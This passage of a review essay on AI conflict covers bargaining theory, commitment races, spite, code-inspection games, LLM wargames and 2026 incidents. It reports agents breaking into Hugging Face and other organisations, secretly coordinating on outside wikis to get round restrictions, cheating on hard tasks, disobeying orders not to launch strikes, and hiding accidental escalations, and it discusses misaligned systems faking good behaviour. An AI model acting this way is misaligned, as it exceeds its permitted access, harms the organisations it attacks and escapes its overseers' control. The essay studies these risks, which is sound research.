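  - it is insufficient, so that aligned systems can still fight in ways their principals would reject, or
  - it is unnecessary, so that people can make even misaligned systems less inclined to fight.

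A tree like this shows only that such research could help. Clifton and colleagues assume without argument that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to be worth studying. They expect the real disagreements to be about quantities, such as how likely each kind of conflict is and how much any piece of research would change those odds.

### Secrets and promises

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon's explanations of war. Private information is as much of a problem for two machines as for two governments, especially when a system can prove its strength only by revealing the source of that strength. Suppose systems A and B both want a data centre worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. A has found a flaw in B's defences that gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning. B doesn't know about the flaw and thinks the odds are even. A therefore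 expects 70 from a fight and B expects 40, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

A could correct B's estimate by describing the flaw, but B would then repair it and the odds really would be even. Merely claiming to be strong would not convince B. So they fight, although B's true expected payoff from fighting is only 10 and both would do better with any split that gives A between 70 and 90.

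Now suppose neither side has a secret, but B will finish building a much stronger successor in a month. Today the odds are even and each side expects 40 from a fight. Once the successor is running, A will have a 10 per cent chance of winning and will expect nothing from a fight, so B will be able to demand almost everything. B would promise today to leave A 45 for good, since keeping 55 is better than the 40 it expects from a fight. But nothing will make B keep that promise once it is stronger, so A attacks now. Clifton notes that B could prevent the attack if it could commit to not growing much stronger, or to compensating A for its weaker position.

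### Commitment races

The ability to make binding promises can start a fight. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must now swerve or crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems could end up racing to make commitments before one another. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent makes threats whenever it thinks the victim will give in, and it gives in to credible threats unless it is worried about its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to everyone who learns of the commitment before making their own. Each agent would be better off if they all thought for longer before committing,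 but each gains by committing sooner than the others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simple example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026). Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done so.

Whether it makes sense to take that risk depends on what each system expects the other to do. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight would destroy all of it. If both systems wait, they split it equally. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit, they get nothing. A system does better on average by committing if it thinks there is less than a 20 per cent chance that the other will commit. Two systems that each put that chance at 10 per cent would both commit and lose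 everything, even though each had calculated correctly from its own estimate.

Larger demands make the problem worse. With a demand for 90, a system that waits gets only 10 if the other commits, so committing is better as long as the chance of that is below 80 per cent.

Two well-intentioned AI systems could still fight if they disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but use different standards for what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

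These standards often agree, but not always. Suppose AI systems A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of the most each could use. If each system is committed to the standard that favours it, they demand about 117 units between them, and each is committed to punishing the other for a demand it considers unfair.

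Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent system might not see the disaster coming, because the incentive to commit early pushes systems to do so before they have thought the matter through. A system might therefore make its most important commitments while it was still fairly naive. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but he argues that AI systems may be different. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system could do it by altering its own code, and some AI systems might have little fear of retaliation. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

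### Systems that are inclined to fight

So far, each system has wanted the prize and seen fighting as a drawback. A spiteful system would also count some of its rival's losses as gains. In the first section's example, with a prize of 100, both sides preferred settling to fighting if A got between 40 and 80. Suppose instead that each values a loss of 1 to the other as much as a gain of 0.5 to itself. The range then shrinks to between about 53 and 67. If each values the other's loss as much as an equal gain to itself, only one acceptable split remains, and neither gains anything by settling.

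Clifton also describes *unforgivingness*, in which an agent would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it most prefers. Two unforgiving systems that preferred different settlements would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit. He considers such extremes unlikely. Milder versions matter more because they narrow the bargaining range, so a fight can start over a secret or a broken promise that the parties could otherwise have resolved peacefully. A taste for risk has a similar effect.

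Developers could produce spite by accident. If they train two systems side by side and keep whichever scores higher, a system can improve its chances of being kept by giving up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. Biologists have proposed that evolution can favour spite in much the same way. A system that learns from human examples might also fail to correct for biases that make people more quarrelsome than they would want to be. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes this as the empirical half of its research.

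A system might even choose to become vengeful. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI could have reason to change its own goals so that it could threaten, promise or resist blackmail more effectively. For example, a system that wants revenge can threaten it without bluffing. The change only works if others can at least partly observe it, because a hidden desire for revenge deters nobody. If AI systems could see more of each other's goals, they might therefore benefit from having some of the preferences that make fighting more likely.

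### Reading one another's code

Openness could also help AI systems reach agreements that people cannot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest illustration, two players each get, say, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. Because the programs can read each other, a player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other side is bound to cooperate too, which people can rarely do.

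*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two such programs. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. CliqueBot's weakness is that it would also defect against an equally cooperative program written slightly differently.

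DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", gets round this by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they are allowed to search for long enough proofs. The copies do so even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove.

AI systems will rarely know each other's code completely. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that receive only partial information, such as the fact that the other player belongs to the same family of models. In their simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation when successful programs became more common over time.

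Mutual inspection might also help when a system has secrets to protect. In the earlier example, A could not prove its strength without revealing the flaw in B's defences. Clifton suggests that two systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies examine each other, and have them report back only what the originals need for a bargain. A's copy could show B's copy the flaw, and B would learn only that its chance of winning was 20 per cent. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents that can disclose private information conditionally can reach efficient outcomes without an outside mediator.

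These methods work only if each system knows that the code it inspects is the code its rival runs. A dishonest system could present peaceful code for inspection and run something else. Even the right code may reveal little, because a modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that its own developers struggle to interpret. Goldstein expects this opacity to cause bargaining failures between AI and humanity, and two AI systems could face the same difficulty. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that programs respond to the inferred meaning of each other's code instead of relying on formal proofs. This is more practical but less reliable than a valid proof, because the inference can be wrong.

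Some of the obstacles are computational. Clifton suggests that the willingness of a complex AI civilisation to fight might be impossible to summarise, so that others could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study how hard it is to decide whether agents can improve on their default outcome through a type of verifiable commitment called a safe Pareto improvement. They find efficient methods in some settings but prove that the problem is NP-hard in others, meaning that nobody knows a method that is always fast on large cases. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the result doesn't show that the disputes AI systems actually have would be hard to settle.

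Timing may be a bigger problem than computation. Early systems might be able to launch a destructive cyberattack long before they could redesign themselves to be transparent. Even systems that knew how to build more transparent successors might put it off if the work was slow and a rival could use that time to get ahead. Clifton thinks this is most plausible early in a multipolar takeoff, when several systems are gaining power at once.

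Making an AI system's threats only slightly more credible might worsen conflict, because the system may make more threats and so carry out more of them when victims refuse to give in.

### Would very capable systems simply cooperate?

Many people who think about advanced AI expect it to overcome these difficulties. Allan Dafoe, who has researched cooperation between AI systems, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the view that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

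The best argument for this hypothesis is that AI systems could merge into a single agent. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that they could do this by combining their utility functions. Suppose one system wants to build telescopes and another wants to build solar farms. They could jointly design a successor that values both and give it everything they own. Neither could later break the agreement, because neither would still control anything. People can't do anything comparable, because they can't specify their children's values or hand over power to them at birth.

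Developers can explore many more designs for a mind than evolution did, and some of those minds will probably be far better than humans at coordinating. If groups that coordinate well outcompete groups that don't, the most powerful systems will tend to be good at coordinating.

Sceptics have pointed out that AI systems may have no explicit utility functions to combine, and that some of their other traits could make cooperation harder. A program that can copy itself anywhere is difficult to punish for breaking a promise. AI systems could also differ from one another far more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

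But even a perfect merger would not settle how much weight the successor should give to telescopes. One system may insist on 60 per cent and the other on 50. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, regards this as the central weakness of the optimistic view. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to enforce it, whereas in Chicken each wants the other to swerve. Greater capability should help with enforcement, but it may not help when each side is trying to outdo an equally capable opponent.

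A popular proposal is to demand a fair share and to reject offers more often the more unfair they are. Suppose an equal split is fair and a rival demands 60 out of 100. If you accept five times in six and the rival gets nothing when you refuse, it gets 50 on average, no more than it would from an equal split. This works on a rival that adjusts its demand to your policy. DiGiovanni points out that the rival may have refused to take your policy into account, for the same reason that you refused to be influenced by its demand. You would then fight one time in six. The proposal succeeds if nearly everyone adopts it and agrees on what is fair, but systems with different training and different past opponents may not converge on it.

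Another suggestion is that an AI system could follow whatever policy a wiser version of its past self would have committed to, and ignore information that would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent foolish commitments, such as one made by a system that had overlooked a fair compromise. But if two systems both refuse to be influenced by each other's demands, they are in effect playing a game of Chicken in which neither can react to the other. Each has a reason to stand firm if it expects the other to back down.

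At least one optimist has underestimated this difficulty. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence, appeared in April 2025, and within days its author added a note admitting to "a potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author still thought the method might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster, which would be valuable but much less than solving the problem.

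Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, question whether more capability will bring cooperation. Developers mostly train and test AI on fixed data and benchmarks, which do not react to it, but once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to what it does. Several stable patterns of behaviour are then usually possible, some much worse than others, and a system that is good at its own task can still end up in a bad one.

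Clifton and colleagues give the example of pricing algorithms that have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. This hurt customers, even though the algorithms cooperated rather well with one another. Peace between AI systems could likewise harm people, a danger that Clifton and colleagues mention but do not analyze.

The hypothesis explains fairly convincingly how advanced systems might enforce a bargain, but less convincingly how they would agree on its terms. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because fair demands are acceptable to more opponents and so carry less risk, but he objects to treating this as assured. The hypothesis also covers only sufficiently advanced systems, so it could be true even if weaker systems had already fought a ruinous war or locked their successors into incompatible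 demands.

### When aligned systems fight

AI systems that are trying to do what their principals want could still fight by mistake. Clifton and colleagues argue that this would happen only if the systems lacked some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstood what their principals want, and if consulting the principals also failed to prevent the fight.

Suppose two governments each put an AI system in charge of defending their satellites. Each system has inferred from official speeches that its government would never tolerate the loss of a satellite. Privately, both governments would accept losing a dozen to avoid a war. A piece of debris then destroys one satellite and cuts the systems' links to their capitals. The system that lost the satellite blames the other side and retaliates, and the other system strikes back. The two countries are at war before anyone restores the links, even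 though both systems were trying to serve their governments and neither government wanted a war.

The war in this example is an unendorsed conflict. Clifton and colleagues judge whether a conflict is unendorsed by what the principals would have approved, on reflection, at the time they deployed their systems. If later approval counted, an AI adviser could gradually persuade a leader that a rival deserved destruction, and the attack would then count as endorsed.

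Consultation can also come too late. A hurried developer might release a system whose design prevents it from proving its intentions to others, and discover the problem only when a rival refuses to trust it. Or a principal might never have considered how the system should bargain with someone with a different idea of fairness. The system would then have to guess how bad its principal thinks a conflict would be and how the principal would want to think about such questions.

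Aligned AI systems might help solve these problems, and could eventually do the research much faster than people. But *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) argues that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the systems themselves, and that developers are in a better position to coordinate than their more far-sighted successors. If early systems have already made conflicting commitments, better advice later will not undo them.

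Clifton and colleagues exclude cases in which human overseers order their AI systems into a clearly unjustified conflict. If a ruler tells an AI-commanded army to seize a neighbour's territory, and would give the same order after careful reflection, the army's obedience is not a technical failure. Better bargaining software would not change what the ruler wants, so preventing the invasion is a task for deterrence, diplomacy or politics.

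This exclusion is one of the clearest statements of the difference between conflict that arises from how AI systems make decisions and human conflict carried out with AI. It also usefully divides delegated conflict. The satellite war is a failure that better AI design might prevent, but the ruler's invasion is not, even though AI systems gave the tactical orders in both.

The distinction is less clear in practice because it depends on what people would approve of after reflection. For example, a president who orders a strike in a panic and always regrets it might never have endorsed it on reflection. Clifton and colleagues admit that this idea is vague, but they accept the vagueness because they want to separate what technical work on AI could achieve from what would require changing the minds of those who give the orders. They try to use examples in which reflection would obviously lead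 people to reject the conflict.

### Influencing systems that are already misaligned

If alignment fails, developers might still be able to affect how a system treats its rivals. It would be hard to teach a misaligned system a sophisticated approach to bargaining, since it would use what it learned to pursue its own goals. Clifton and colleagues have more hope for cruder measures, such as not training the system to be spiteful.

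In one thought experiment, two AI systems guard vaults and report to human overseers on what is happening inside. The overseers train them together and repeatedly select the one that earns the higher score. It may be impossible to predict whether the systems will end up caring about honest reports, approval or something stranger, but the overseers can tell that this contest rewards each system for lowering the other's score. They could remove that incentive by scoring the systems separately, even if they don't know how to make either one honest.

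Human evolution offers a loose parallel. An observer of early humans could have guessed from the competition among them that they would sometimes want to help one another and sometimes want to do harm, though the observer might not have foreseen exactly what people would come to care about.

A misaligned system may at some point understand its training well enough to behave as its developers wish just to protect its real goals. Developers would need to intervene before then, because rewarding good behaviour would afterwards do little to change those goals. The approach also assumes that spite learned in training would extend to new opponents. A system that had learned only to lower the score of one other vault guard might be harmless to everyone else, but one that had learned to work out what any rival wants and obstruct it would be dangerous to every rival it met.

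## What do experiments and recent incidents show about each kind?

Most of the experimental evidence comes from games in which large language models lead or advise imaginary states, or share an imaginary fishery. Researchers count how often the states go to war or the fish run out. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations, but in most of those incidents they acted against people rather than each other.

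### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do, and then chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was not deliberate.

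Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme steps. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

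GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It rarely reached nuclear use and never won in open-ended games, but it reached nuclear use in every game with a deadline and won 75 per cent of them. A government that had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it peaceful. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot be sure that the deadline alone made the difference.

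Some of the obstacles to settlement that Fearon described appeared in these games. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but most of its mid-level escalations went further than it had announced. It also sometimes hid that an escalation was accidental, because its rival might think it was planned. This is an example of private information that one side has a motive to misrepresent. In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, the models argued in every game for acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. But the rising power's instructions said that its opportunity might not come again, so the result partly reflects the instructions.

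Payne also concludes that conflict moved faster when the two sides found each other credible, which would support the worry that making AI systems' threats more believable could make conflict worse. However, he compares only three games, each with a model playing itself, and their results differ too much to establish the pattern. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, went nuclear on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, but they played for 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini rated each other low on credibility and went nuclear on turn 1.

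The simulated wars were delegated conflicts, since the models made decisions for states that the scenario had already put at odds. Payne thinks the simulations are relevant mainly to how models advise humans. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already help shape human strategists' discussions.

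### What makes the models escalate?

Such results are usually compared with an older experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. The simulations started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each one ten times. All five models escalated at first. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the worst.

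In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful opening with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37. When they asked the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average fell by 57 per cent and the nuclear actions stopped. Making the model's output less random cut the average by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that, and a government that wanted a tougher adviser could presumably write a prompt with the opposite effect. But the experiment shows that a few dozen words from the user can change the result substantially.

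League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the games themselves cause much of the escalation. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. The players set their own agendas and found ways to avoid war, even after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were launched only when Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times.

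League and Dawson's players could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. Payne's scoring may also have had an effect, because every game had a winner and a compromise could not count as a success for both sides.

League and Dawson contrast their explanation with one from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy, with much less about how crises calm down. To test the two explanations, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only the source of the goals and the way players choose moves. The result would affect what a funder should pay for, because the people who write a system's instructions can do most to prevent escalation caused by its goals, while developers can do most to prevent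 escalation caused by training data.

League and Dawson quote Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. In Payne's main results, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, which do not themselves kill anyone. The summary from his university, King's College London, also refers to threats. Both claims could be true, because a game can involve nuclear use even if only one side uses the weapons.

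Some models have also disobeyed orders not to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes that their supervisor had forbidden, and in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger. Because the models disobeyed, the result is stronger evidence about the control of AI systems than about their advice or bargaining.

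### Advice and the people who receive it

Studies of AI advisers bear more directly on human war. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the country being advised and the wording of the scenario to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each one to every model five times. In the crisis scenarios, the options were to hold back, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

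Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the crisis scenarios. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. All five answers to the same prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Two ministries that consulted the same system could therefore get opposite advice.

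The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states rely more on nuclear threats than others. The study has no human answers to the same questions, so it cannot show whether the models are more warlike than the officials they might advise.

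The list of options can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. On arms control, the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues let them reject both options in a small follow-up, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Most real bargains begin with conditional offers, so a list without them leaves out much of the bargaining range.

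Models can look far more warlike in other experimental designs. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent presented the decision as a game, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Launching always guaranteed victory. Five of the nine models recommended it in nearly every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it less often. When its side was already winning easily, it chose to launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with English prompts, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent.

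GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these nuclear studies. It recommended a launch at least 93 per cent of the time in Touchent's game, reached nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Different counting methods explain part of the gap, because a long game gives a player many chances to use a weapon. But Touchent's game and the study by Jensen and colleagues both asked for a single decision, and their results still differ widely. A launch rate from one game is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would recommend a launch in a real crisis.

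Bad advice can cause a war only if somebody acts on it. Rivera and colleagues feared that people would approve an AI system's proposals with minimal thought and so leave it in charge. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports a more reassuring experiment, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike could do a lot of harm to bystanders.

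In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify a target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and decide whether to change their answer. The cadets were better than similar members of the public at judging when to trust the algorithm.

Distrusting an automated system can be as deadly as trusting it blindly. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Both experiments also concern the choice of targets, and a president who has ten minutes to answer a reported missile attack may treat advice differently from a cadet filling in a survey.

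### Does a wargame test advisers or combatants?

Payne's results and those of Rivera and colleagues can be read in two ways. Someone who studies human war can treat each move as the advice a model would have given a president, while someone who studies conflict between AI systems can treat the two models as agents that failed to reach a settlement. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) covers both readings when it describes the work of Rivera and colleagues as a warning about "AI tools or agents" in military decision-making. The games are limited as evidence about advice because they included no human who might refuse it, and as evidence about conflict between AI systems because the models had no aims of their own.

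A better experiment would keep the model and the crisis the same and change only the model's role. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists three roles: a chatbot that advises people, a system that proposes actions but cannot carry them out, and an agent with authority to act. Suppose the same model starts a war in 10 per cent of games when officers make the final decision and in 40 per cent when it acts alone. That would mean the officers were holding it back and the danger comes from delegating the decision to the model.

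Human players should also go through the crisis without any AI, as in the staff test from the first section. If they start a war as often as the model does, the scenario is probably the cause. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made a similar comparison, between 107 national security experts and players simulated by models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

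Another version would apply the other test by removing the human quarrel. Each model would have its own goal, such as running as many calculations as possible in a shared data centre, and would not represent a government. Only the fights in that version would be AI-to-AI conflict in the strict sense.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, have already varied a model's role in this way, though for a business decision. They tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini would keep putting money into a failing division. As the investor, it gave the division it had originally backed less than a quarter of the new money. As an adviser, it rejected all 500 plans to reinvest in a failing division. But when two copies of the model decided together as equals, they backed the failing division in 99 per cent of trials, compared with 46 per cent when one was in charge and the other only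 advised. The results can't be compared exactly because they were measured differently in each role, but a model that gives sensible advice may still make a foolish decision when it has to decide with another model.

### Do more capable models cooperate better?

The best-known test of cooperation between language models is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out the rules. A group of agents shares a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. The game lasts up to twelve rounds, and in each round every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5. In the original game, the agents can talk between rounds.

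If five agents each catch 10 fish a round, the 50 left grow back to 100, and the agents can catch 600 in total over the twelve rounds. If each tries to catch 12 instead, the stock recovers only to 80 and then to 40, and the third round empties the lake. The total catch is then 160, and every agent ends up with less than if they had all kept to 10.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small share of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to work out the long-term effects of their catches. This suggests more capable models should do better, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models did survive more often. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation,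 and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

These findings fit together if capability helps with only some obstacles. Better arithmetic will help an agent that empties the lake because it cannot do the sums, but an agent that wants a larger share than its neighbours will accept may only become better at arguing for it. Payne's leaders were good at predicting each other. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by only 85 points on average, on a scale that went up to 1,000, and it used what it learned to win rather than to settle. This supports DiGiovanni's objection to the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis, at least for present models.

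Payne also describes an earlier tournament that he ran with Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously against hostile opponents. Developers choosing between such agents for a competitive market may find the more cooperative one too easy to exploit.

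*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim by letting five agents who fish the same lake discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for overfishing, transfer its fish to others or expel it from the group. This is nearer to conflict than ordinary GovSim, since the agents can now harm one another on purpose. In the harshest version, the lake cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws to expel members, which might have saved the rest, but almost never passed them, and so put the whole group at risk.

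Overfishing is a conflict only in the broad sense that Hammond and colleagues use. The agents in ordinary GovSim cannot threaten or attack, and they compete because the experimenter told them to maximise their catch. They are also often copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses copies deliberately to keep the agents equally able, and still relies on older models such as GPT-4.1. Copies can predict each other unusually well, so they may cooperate more easily than differently trained systems from rival developers. GovSim is therefore useful for finding failures of cooperation, but it is weak evidence about whether misaligned AI systems would fight.

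### Agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the causes included operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and tasks so difficult that the agents resorted to cheating. The agents also used outside websites as message boards, although their instructions did not allow it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026), they posed as moderators on a German-language wiki and used it to exchange tips on getting round OpenAI's restrictions.

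The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents belongs with conflict between humans and AI. It did not arise from a dispute between Hugging Face and the company whose agents attacked it, and obedient staff would not have carried it out. Geo News' *AI company Hugging Face faces cyberattack carried out by an AI agent* (2026), written before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, described the attack as seeming like "AI vs AI" because Hugging Face had used a language model to analyse it. But that model was the defenders' tool and had no dispute with the attackers, and the attacking agents worked together.

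The incident is relevant to AI-to-AI conflict because it shows that agents can find ways to cooperate that their developer never approved. This is only mild support for the view that AI systems will coordinate well, because these agents came from one developer and had no reason to compete. The incident also shows that cooperation between AI systems can harm people.

Other incidents in 2026 followed the same pattern, and each harmed people and their organisations. In January an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target in a hacking exercise unreachable, looked for another way in, and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In October India's cybersecurity agency said that AI agents being tested had broken into the systems of several Indian organisations, according to Report's *AI agents hack systems of several companies in India* (2026).

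An attack on the AI company Perplexity in late October and November 2026 came closer to a clash between agents with rival principals. Someone instructed an AI agent to steal access to commercial AI models. Perplexity described the campaign as "one operator prompt, hundreds of self-directed tasks", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the agent sent up to 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's AI agent detected the probing and alerted the security team. The attacking agent did not breach Perplexity, but it got into the systems of two other companies.

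The attacker and Perplexity had opposing interests, and each used an agent, but the agents never faced a choice between fighting and settling. A person had decided to attack, and Perplexity's agent reported to people. A skilled and obedient human hacker would have tried the same thing more slowly. The case is best read as human wrongdoing that AI made faster and cheaper, with the tactics delegated to an agent. It is good evidence that such delegation already works, but it doesn't show how AI agents bargain.

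### What evidence is missing

For human conflict, the largest gap in the evidence is how a model's recommendation affects a leader's decision. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, and for experts to answer the same scenarios as the models to provide a baseline. Researchers could have teams of experienced officials play a crisis with and without AI advice and compare how often they go to war. This would measure the effect of the advice on human decisions, which can't be measured by counting a model's own choices.

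Most experiments on delegated conflict lack real principals, the people or institutions an AI agent acts for. If a government exists only in a prompt, researchers cannot ask whether it would have approved of the war on reflection. An experiment could instead have two people with opposed interests each write down which deals they would accept, then send agents to negotiate for them. If the talks fail even though both lists include the same deal, researchers can check whether an agent misread its principal, which is a failure of control, or both agents were faithful but missed the deal, which is a failure of cooperation.

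The evidence is thinnest for AI-to-AI conflict. A language model in the role of a president may just imitate presidents. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Such imitation is weak evidence of how an AI system would pursue its own aims. More relevant experiments would pit systems from different developers against each other, let them make binding commitments or inspect one another, and take away something they had learned to value if they fought.

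Incident records cannot fill this gap yet. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models and still missed one. Hugging Face and Perplexity had security teams that noticed when something was wrong, but if two agents ruined each other's work on a neglected server, there might be no victim to report it.

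## Which research agendas address which kind?

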